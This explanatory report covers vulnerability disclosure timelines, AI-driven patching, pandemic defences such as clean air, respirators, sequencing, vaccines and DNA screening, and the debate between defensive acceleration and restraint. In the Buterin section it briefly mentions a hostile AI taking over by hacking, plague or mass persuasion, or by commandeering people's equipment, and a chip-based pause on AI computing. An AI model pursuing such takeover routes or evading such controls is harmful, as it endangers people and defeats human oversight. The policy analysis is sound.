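*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 16 November 2026) shortens the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will normally wait 30 days for serious ones and 45 days for others, instead of 90. It is also giving maintainers a further 30 days to deal with serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline.

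Anthropic's reason is that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Suppose somebody else has a 10 per cent chance of finding it each week. The chance that nobody else finds it within 90 days is then about 26 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for 30 days. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws, but only because they repair what they find, so a flaw that both sides know about is still dangerous while it waits for a maintainer to fix it.

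If maintainers can't write patches faster, though, the new policy will leave more flaws public and unpatched. Anthropic plans to reduce this risk by including a patch or temporary protection with each report where possible, and by agreeing on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the software in critical infrastructure. Whether the policy protects people will depend largely on how well these measures work.

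### Attacks in October 2026

Users may have little time to install an update after a flaw is disclosed. On 21 October the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, disclosed a serious flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library that many programs include. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a security company announced on 26 October that it had recorded attacks using the flaw. Most British businesses have no policy of installing updates within two weeks, and even an organisation that followed such a policy could have updated too late.

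Google's programmers had added a fix to Brotli's public code on 27 February, but they issued no warning and no new version. For eight months, anyone who studied the code could have noticed the fix, while ordinary users had no reason to act. This complicates Anthropic's point about unannounced patches, because such a patch should be counted as a completed repair but does little for users who don't know they need it.

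Also on 21 October, the developers of PHP released fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. According to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), follow-up work to a security audit funded by the German government had revealed early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Repairing it required deep expertise and difficult decisions about compatibility with other software. The PHP Foundation blamed a lack of resources and weaknesses in its own decision-making, but said its paid engineers had made intensive repair work possible.

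### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that AI could leave many organisations worse off even if it helps the best defenders. These "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They have mostly avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets.

AI could remove that protection even if nothing changes at the organisation. Suppose an attack on a small company brings in $2,000 on average and requires $5,000 of skilled labour. Criminals who want a profit won't attack it. If AI reduces the cost to $500, that company and thousands like it become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of prison.

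They also argue that AI helps attackers exploit newly announced flaws sooner. The announcement and the patch show attackers what to look for in systems that nobody has updated. A large increase in patches could therefore protect companies that install them within days while exposing companies that take months. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

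Murphy and Stone's main examples are from 2017. The WannaCry attack affected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. At Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, staff received a warning about a critical flaw in March and patched most of their systems within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax noticed in late July.

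Equifax had a security team and a senior executive in charge of it. Years earlier, an audit had found eight deficiencies in how the company handled patches and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems and automatic patching tools. The company set deadlines but didn't make the improvements in time. Money for another audit would probably have achieved very little.

Both attacks predate modern AI, so they are evidence that slow patching is dangerous, but not that AI is increasing the danger. The argument about cost is plausible, but there is no clear evidence yet that AI has caused a general increase in attacks. The attacks on Brotli within five days are more recent evidence about speed, though nobody has shown that AI made them faster.

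### A contest that rewarded patches

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its AI Cyber Challenge to award more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew how many there were.

In the August 2025 final, the systems found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent, or about 80 per cent of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

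The difference between 80 per cent in the contest and 12 per cent in Glasswing doesn't mean that the contest systems were better at repair, because their patches only had to satisfy the organisers' tests. Outside the contest, a maintainer has to decide whether a patch will break other people's software and then support it for years, and users have to install it. The contest is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of writing patches, so the bottlenecks are probably review and installation.

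### Paying for repair

Detection and repair are complements, so a funder who pays only for detection may get a longer list of known flaws but few additional repairs. In the example of maintainers who can patch 5 flaws a week, a second team of the same size would double repairs, while a better scanner would add none. Detection without repair can increase the danger if somebody leaks the findings or the disclosure deadline passes before a patch is ready.

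OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, wants governments to pay for audits and the expertise, testing and maintenance that follow them, and to support the installation of fixes. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, which can pay for scans and draft patches but not for a maintainer's salary. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that will help maintainers sort through reports.

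Another option is to remove code that attackers could reach instead of repairing it one flaw at a time. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an effort by Anthropic to do this for 25 open-source projects. Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Deleting an unused feature removes every flaw in it, including those nobody has found, and leaves maintainers less code to look after. Removal is harder when some customers still depend on the feature.

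A funder can also pay for fewer, better reports. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks each finding and gathers evidence for it before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The project is tiny compared with Glasswing, and the figure is Cornelißen's own, but the approach takes up much less of volunteers' time. Before paying for a large scan, a funder could ask maintainers how many reports they can handle each month, and spend the rest of the money on people to write and test patches.

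## Pandemic defence as a test: blocking, detecting and treating disease

In pandemic defence, as in software security, finding a threat helps only if people can act on the discovery. Responding to a virus is slower, because a software company can send a patch to every customer overnight, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, usually months after a new virus has started to spread.

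The biologist Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) groups defences by what they do. Screening DNA orders can delay people who want to obtain a dangerous pathogen, sequencing can detect an outbreak, and protective equipment and clean air can defend people during it. Esvelt puts less weight on vaccines because he thinks they could arrive too late in a deliberate attack.

### Protection against an unknown pathogen

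A vaccine developer needs to know which virus to target, but a filter works on any particle of the right size. Altering a virus to escape existing immunity would not help it get past a filter, because it would still travel in the droplets and particles that people breathe out.

A school can therefore install filters years before anyone knows what the next pandemic will be. If the filters also reduce ordinary infections among pupils, the school benefits in the meantime, which makes filters easier to promote than equipment kept in a warehouse. Their main limit is that they don't stop diseases spread by mosquitoes or dirty water.

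| Technology | Do people need to know the pathogen first? | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation and filters | No | Higher energy use |
| Far-ultraviolet light | No | The lamps produce some ozone |
| Respirators | No | An attacker could stockpile them before an attack |
| Untargeted sequencing | No, but analysts have to recognise the threat | Samples can contain people's genetic data |
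| DNA synthesis screening | Mostly yes | Details of what it looks for could help an attacker |
| Vaccines | Usually yes | Developers may handle dangerous viruses, and a state could vaccinate its own population before an attack |

Ventilation and filters are probably the hardest pandemic defences to misuse. They stay in the building, protect whoever is inside and require no research on dangerous pathogens.

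### Respirators

An N95 respirator seals against the face and filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, while a surgical mask lets air leak in around the edges. An elastomeric respirator has a reusable rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters, so it can last through a long epidemic.

The most encouraging trial took place in Beijing hospitals, where Raina MacIntyre and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,669 health workers to wear surgical masks throughout their shifts, N95s throughout their shifts, or N95s only for risky procedures. In the surgical-mask group, 17 per cent developed a respiratory illness, compared with 7 per cent of those who wore N95s all the time. But Lewis Radonovich and colleagues (2019) found no advantage for N95s in a larger American trial, where about 8 per cent of the N95 group and about 7 per cent of the surgical-mask group caught influenza. The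 American workers wore their respirators only near patients, so they could have caught influenza elsewhere.

Outside hospitals, the problem is getting people to wear masks or respirators at all. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in a randomised trial covering about 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and COVID-19 infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. If the effect scales in proportion, universal use of the same masks might have prevented roughly 30 per cent of these infections, but nobody has tested that. The trial didn't test respirators, so it can't show how well they would work.

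Elastomeric respirators are ready to use, and stockpiling them would cost a modest amount. If each one costs $30, equipping 50 million workers in hospitals, food supply, power and water would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and spare filters. A government has to buy them before a pandemic, because factories can't supply everyone in the first weeks, as the shortages of 2020 showed. Workers also need to practise fitting them.

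### Cleaner indoor air

People can clean indoor air by replacing it with outdoor air, passing it through a filter, or killing the microbes in it with ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers usually aim them at the space above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye, so these lamps can shine on the air people are breathing, provided the exposure stays within safety limits and ventilation removes the ozone the lamps produce.

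Far-ultraviolet light has performed well in the laboratory. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number alive in the air by 98 per cent within five minutes. Ventilation would have to replace the air about 184 times an hour to match this, and many offices get only a few air changes an hour. But the experiment did not test whether the lamps prevent people from getting ill.

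The evidence from buildings is more mixed. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found about 74 per cent fewer COVID-19 infections in the 316 with mechanical ventilation. The reduction was at least 80 per cent in classrooms with the higher ventilation rates. But the study wasn't randomised, and the schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways.

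A randomised trial in four Australian care homes was less encouraging. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put germicidal ultraviolet appliances in shared areas and recorded about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections per period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A secondary analysis of weekly infections did find a reduction of about 12 per cent. Residents could still infect each other in bedrooms, or infect a carer during close contact, where cleaning the air in shared areas does not help.

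Filters and fans are ordinary products, and a portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. Far-ultraviolet lamps are also on sale, but they are much less common in buildings. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols. It sets a rate of clean air per person for use during an outbreak, but building owners have to follow it only if a government or a contract adopts it. The lack of good trials is probably a bigger obstacle than the technology, because owners can't easily justify the expense with results from a test chamber.

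### How two partial measures can stop an epidemic

Most of these measured effects are too small to stop a pandemic alone, but together they could, because an epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

Suppose each case infects three others. Cleaner air that cuts transmission by 40 per cent would reduce this to 1.8, and respirators that cut it by 50 per cent would reduce it to 1.5. The epidemic would keep growing with either measure alone. With both, each case would infect 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, and the epidemic would die out.

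| Measures | New infections per case | Cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.9 million |
| Cleaner air | 1.8 | About 36,000 |
| Respirators | 1.5 | About 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | About 35 |

Respirators remove 1.5 infections per case when used alone and only 0.9 when the air is already clean, but the smaller reduction is the one that takes the epidemic below the threshold. A funder who looked only at the reduction in infections per case would miss this and think the measures got in each other's way.

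The example assumes that nobody is immune at the start and that people keep up both measures. It also assumes that each measure cuts the same share of transmission whether or not the other is in use. If both prevented the same infections, for example because they worked only in the same offices, the combined cut would be 50 per cent and the epidemic would continue.

The most doubtful assumption is that the measures apply everywhere. If 40 per cent of transmission happens at home, where people take off their respirators and have no filters, the two measures together reduce new infections per case only to 1.74. Even perfect protection outside the home would reduce them only to 1.2. The margin is thin even if the measures do apply everywhere, because they would leave a virus with 3.5 infections per case just above the threshold.

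Measures that miss the threshold can still slow an epidemic. If each round of infection takes five days, an epidemic grows from 100 to a million new cases per round in about 42 days with no measures and about 114 days with respirators alone. Those extra ten weeks could be enough to start using a vaccine.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Laboratories can test a sample for a particular virus, or they can sequence all the genetic material in it. Targeted testing is cheaper and more sensitive, but it misses any virus that nobody thought to look for. Untargeted sequencing can find such a virus, although analysts have to pick out a few fragments of it from a huge amount of bacterial and other genetic material.

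One wastewater sample can cover everyone connected to a sewer, including people with no symptoms. Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) sequenced the coronavirus in San Diego's wastewater and found new variants up to 14 days before they appeared in doctors' samples. In the epidemic above with no protective measures, responding 14 days earlier would mean facing about 22 times fewer new cases. But the San Diego team sampled unusually densely and was tracking variants of a known virus, so surveillance for an entirely new pathogen would probably give a shorter lead, or none.

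Sequencing patients' samples covers fewer people but shows who is ill and with what. Charles Chiu's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on seven years of untargeted sequencing of spinal fluid from patients with suspected brain infections. The test detected 63 per cent of the infections that doctors eventually diagnosed, which is too few for it to replace other tests, but about a fifth of the diagnoses depended on it alone.

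Progress since then has been uneven. NHS England announced in late 2024 that it would expand its rapid sequencing of respiratory samples, which had been running at one London hospital, to up to 30 sites. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the American wastewater programme's budget from $125 million to about $25 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

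Someone must also have the authority and equipment to respond to an early warning. Health officials who receive an ambiguous result from sewage testing have to decide whether to disrupt a city over what may be a laboratory error. On weak evidence, they can more easily start measures that are cheap and do little harm if the alarm is false, such as running air filters faster and handing out respirators.

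### Vaccines within 100 days

Vaccines have the best evidence of all these technologies. The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine randomly assigned more than 43,000 people to receive the vaccine or a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group, which is an efficacy of 95 per cent. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) used a model to estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

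The weakness of vaccines is delay. Britain authorised the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Designing a vaccine took very little of that time, and Moderna gave its candidate to the first volunteer after about nine weeks. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, along with tests and treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, leads the work on vaccines and sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026. Under the plan, researchers develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses beforehand, then adapt the closest one when a new threat appears. Governments keep factories and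 trial sites ready, and may use advance purchase commitments to keep manufacturers interested.

Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths. COVID-19 was a fairly easy case because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. They would have less existing research to adapt for a virus from a neglected family.

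In early 2025, Uganda was able to begin a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, because a candidate vaccine and a trial plan already existed. The trial is good evidence that preparation speeds up a response, but the outbreak ended with too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked.

Broad-spectrum vaccines would avoid some of the delay by protecting against a whole family of viruses before anyone knew which member would spread. Sandberg suggests universal vaccines as an answer to gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. People disagree about whether that research is worthwhile, but a vaccine against the whole family would reduce the danger either way. No large human trial has yet shown that such a vaccine can protect against a pandemic virus.

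In May 2025 the US government announced a $500 million programme for universal vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. In August it wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost as much, although Pfizer and Moderna had used mRNA to develop vaccines quickly. A broad vaccine could be more valuable if it works, but cutting funding for the fastest established method to pay for an unproven one is risky when nobody knows which will be ready in time.

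Antiviral drugs can help people who are already infected. Pfizer's Paxlovid cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89 per cent in a randomised trial of high-risk, unvaccinated adults who started it within three days of their first symptoms. But American regulators didn't authorise it until December 2021, a year after the first vaccines, and patients needed a quick test result to benefit.

### Screening DNA orders

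Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities. Such screening is one of the few defences that could prevent an engineered pandemic from starting, though it does nothing to prevent a natural one.

The list-based method works less well when a threat doesn't resemble something already known. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI-designed sequences may be harder to recognise, and argues that screening needs to become compulsory and technically better. Sandberg likewise thinks developers have to go beyond comparing orders with blacklists.

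Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested several screening programs on harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Some programs missed many of these proteins, but after developers updated them, the programs flagged about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it measured only what the software could recognise. Nobody has measured how many attacks screening would prevent, because attempted attacks are too rare.

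Economic estimates therefore rely on assumptions. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years:

| Policy | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| A condition of EU research funding | About €1.1 billion |
| A legal requirement for everyone | About €4.6 billion |

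RAND Europe estimates that a legal requirement to screen orders would return about €6 for every €1 spent, so the benefits could be several times smaller than it expects and still cover the cost. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British analysis with a lower return of about £3.50 per £1, and report that free screening software has made compliance cheaper. RAND Europe assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, whereas some companies cite $20. However, its model doesn't fully count the long-term effects on innovation, and the study received money from Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening.

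The benefit grows faster than coverage because an attacker may try more than one supplier. Suppose suppliers that screen stop 90 per cent of harmful orders, and an attacker approaches three suppliers at random. If half of all suppliers screen, the chance that all three attempts fail is about 9 per cent. It rises to 37 per cent if four-fifths screen, and to 73 per cent if they all do. Even with half screening, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one supplier will flag an order, and reporting it could start an investigation.

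Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants outsiders to remain unsure which suppliers might let a harmful order through, and DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

### Who has to screen

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the United States relied on voluntary guidance for nucleic acid screening from 2010. The Biden administration made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order in 2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

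The new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now check the screening services against its standards.

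The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that grantees who violate the policy can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised.

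But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a later administration could revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. The major American synthesis companies support this extension. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, security specialists and former officials also supported it in an open letter in June.

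| Place | Rule in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody |
| European Union | No legal requirement; the proposed Biotech Act would create one | Nobody yet |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is only advice, but ministers are considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). In the EU, the EESC (2026), an official advisory committee, wants the Biotech Act to go further by requiring a licence to receive the most worrying products, as governments do for the ingredients of illegal drugs.

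National rules can have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. Suppliers content with a local market would not have this incentive.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports American specialists' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Esvelt welcomes the policy and thinks it will make misuse harder, but says some of its key terms are vague. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness,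 which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

### Replacing self-spreading animal vaccines

A protective technology can itself create risks. Many human diseases start in wild animals, which are too numerous to catch and vaccinate one by one. Scott Nuismer and James Bull (2020) argue that self-spreading vaccines, which a modified virus carries from animal to animal, could suppress dangerous diseases before they reach people. Filippa Lentzos and colleagues (2022) object that a virus released into the wild can evolve and cross borders, and that nobody can recall it. The skills needed to make a vaccine spread could also help someone spread a disease deliberately.

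A substitute has to reach enough animals without relying on a virus that keeps spreading. Rabies control shows this can work. Since the late 1970s, European governments have dropped vaccine-filled baits from aircraft for foxes to eat, and have eliminated fox rabies from most of western and central Europe. Each bait protects only the animal that eats it, so the programmes had to keep distributing baits for years.

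Kevin Bakker and colleagues (2019) put a gel containing a harmless dye on wild vampire bats in Peru. The bats licked it off one another, and it reached roughly one and a half to two other bats for each one treated. A vaccine in such a gel would spread through grooming until the gel ran out. The experiment tested only the delivery method, but it shows that a product can reach untreated animals without a contagious virus.

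If researchers use a virus anyway, Sandberg suggests making the modification non-heritable, so that the virus's descendants don't carry it. This is a useful fallback, but the product's safety would then depend on that feature never failing.

These substitutes cost more per animal than self-spreading vaccines are expected to cost. A funder who wants researchers to choose them may have to pay the difference, and should do so early, while few laboratories have committed to the riskier method.

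### Would better barriers remove the attacker's advantage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favours attackers because a pathogen copies itself while defenders are still working on a cure. AI may also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

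This argument is strongest against defences that respond to a particular pathogen, because the attacker moves first and chooses the pathogen. Barriers mostly avoid this disadvantage. Defenders also don't have to protect everyone, since an epidemic dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A company defending its network is worse off in this respect, because an intruder can get in through a single flaw.

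However, defenders may be unable to reach the threshold if a pathogen is more contagious. They have to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. That is 67 per cent when *R* is 3, 83 per cent when it is 6, and 92 per cent when it is 12. An *R* of 12 is about the lower end of the usual estimates for measles, and no community trial of masks or clean air has cut transmission by close to 92 per cent.

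Good defences might also discourage attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention, detection and response with attribution (working out who caused an outbreak). A government has less reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail and the victim to trace it. Deterrence won't stop a laboratory accident, and may not stop a small group that doesn't care about being caught.

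Whether barriers can overcome the attacker's advantage is still an open question, but researchers could answer much of it without waiting for a pandemic:

- **How much transmission can barriers prevent?** Researchers could randomly assign whole schools, care homes or military bases to get clean air in nearly every shared room, then count infections over several winters. A cut of 60 per cent or more would make the case for barriers much stronger. Repeated results near 10 per cent would mean that most transmission happens where the equipment doesn't reach.
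- **Will people keep respirators on?** Hospitals and power companies could run exercises lasting weeks, with the equipment they would use in an emergency.
- **How early would sequencing find something new?** Officials could add harmless genetic markers to samples without telling the analysts, and record how long they take to raise an alarm.
- **Does screening work in practice?** Authorised testers could check suppliers without warning and give regulators the results in confidence.

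The clean-air trials would need only to measure protection against ordinary influenza and colds, although a barrier that works against them might be less effective against a virus that spreads more easily. Governments could start this winter, and if the results were good, the schools and care homes in the trials would already have the equipment.

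## Whether protection can replace restraint

If clean air and fast software repairs worked well enough, governments could rely on them and let dangerous technologies develop freely. Many researchers doubt that such protections would be enough and also want to slow the most dangerous technologies. Some economists have explored a third policy of speeding up technology in general.

We can compare the three using the simple model of the unprotected period. Suppose, as before, that a danger is due in year 10 and protection in year 20, with a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year in between.

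| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 18.1% |
| Speed up protection by four years | Year 10 | Year 16 | 11.3% |
| Also delay the danger by three years | Year 13 | Year 16 | 5.8% |
| Double the speed of everything | Year 5 | Year 10 | 9.5% |
| Double the speed of everything except protection | Year 5 | Year 20 | 25.9% |

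Restraint halves the remaining risk here, but only if a three-year delay is possible and doesn't also delay protection. General acceleration can do better than speeding up protection alone, or worse than doing nothing, depending on whether protection keeps pace. Supporters of the three policies disagree largely about which of these rows is realistic.

### The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in an essay in late 2023. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. A year later Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated the position and answered critics. His argument rests on four claims:

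1. Technology and economic growth have done people enormous good, so delaying them is very costly.
2. Holding back is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead.
3. People can build technologies that are more useful for protecting than for destroying. He looks for them in biology, computer security, physical security and the spread of information.
4. Protection shouldn't depend on good people being in charge, because governments and other central authorities can cause disasters themselves.

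Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but he thinks efforts to slow technology can't last forever, which fits the historical record of bans.

His claim about what people can build needs the most evidence. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. In this scenario, most buildings already filter their air, and 60 per cent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together these measures bring new infections below one per case. The arithmetic is plausible, but no trial has yet shown an effect that large across a whole community.

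Buterin prefers spreading power partly because he thinks free and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or until someone who promises protection takes permanent control. He also cites COVID-19, where research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic (its origin is still disputed) and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

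This preference excludes some protection that might work. Bostrom's 2019 paper describes a world in which everybody wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to inspect. Such a system might catch someone building a weapon at home. But unlike an air filter, which protects the people in a room without giving anyone power over them, it would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

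A company that publishes its designs and gives up control has less to sell, which also makes protection harder to pay for. Buterin proposes finding better ways to fund public goods. In one method, which he calls deep funding, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects.

### Liability rules and a pause button

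The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there might not be enough time for defences to work. Building them might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but some AI safety researchers expected human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that on this timeline, speeding up good technologies would not be enough. Buterin responded by describing the restraint he would support.

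His first choice is legal liability. He would hold users liable because they decide how to use AI systems, and also the companies that run or develop the systems, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners of computers and biology laboratories a strong reason to secure them, so this form of restraint would also increase demand for protection.

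Liability works best when a harm leaves somebody able to sue and somebody able to pay. Like insurance, it can't cover the collapse of a civilisation. Buterin also concedes that it wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

If he were convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a special chip into industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

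Governments would have to prepare for such a pause years in advance, because hardware made before the rule would lack the chip. Suppose the world's stock of computing power doubles every year and nobody retires old machines. Hardware with the chip would then take 3.3 years to make up 90 per cent of the total, and 6.6 years to make up 99 per cent. A government that waited for clear warning signs before ordering the first chips could easily be too late.

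Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. He sees restraint as useful because it gives people time to build defences against the ways a hostile AI might take over, such as hacking, a plague or mass persuasion. So even Buterin, the best-known supporter of defensive acceleration, doesn't think protection alone is always enough.

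### Does defence have to work everywhere?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, are much more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they argue that some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. They expect that if governments do little, companies will openly release very capable AI models, which would help people make such weapons.

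This objection is strong because a society needs adequate protection against every danger that could destroy it. Suppose there are four independent dangers, three with a 1 per cent chance each of causing a catastrophe and one with a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22.4 per cent. Perfect defences against the three smaller dangers would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

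In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin replied that a society can survive even if attackers have the advantage in one field, because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. He pointed out that although cannons made castles obsolete, it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago.

The reply is persuasive only where the fields are connected. Better computer security can't help somebody who has already inhaled a virus, but it could stop a thief from stealing the virus's design, and DNA screening could stop the thief from ordering the parts. Defenders don't have to win at the final stage if they can reliably stop attacks at an earlier one. However, some of those earlier defences are forms of restraint, including DNA screening, which works by refusing to fill certain orders.

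A better reply may be that restraint also has to work everywhere. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and hope it would lead to an international halt that could last for decades. One country or company that secretly continued could defeat that halt, just as one undefended danger could defeat d/acc.

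A halt to advanced AI training is more practical than most bans because such training has needed many thousands of specialised chips, and governments can monitor large data centres. But if Buterin is right about how quickly capabilities spread to laptops, a halt would become harder to enforce each year. Barnett and Scher have a good argument for adding restraint to defence, but a halt would also need defences against any AI developed despite it.

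### Safety as something rich societies buy

In some economic models, growth can lead people to choose more safety. In the economist Charles Jones's 2016 model, researchers can invent things that raise consumption or things that save lives. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, a rich society moves researchers into safety and accepts slower growth.

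Economists usually describe that fall with a number, *γ*. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2 to the power *γ*. If *γ* is 1.5, somebody whose consumption grows tenfold values an extra dollar about 1/32 as much as before.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and overall spending, as the model predicts. This is only a correlation, and most health spending protects people from ordinary illness rather than catastrophes. Clancy adds that in Jones's main model, growth competes with safety for the same researchers but isn't itself harmful.

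*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) goes further and argues that speeding up technology in general often lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe, through two mechanisms.

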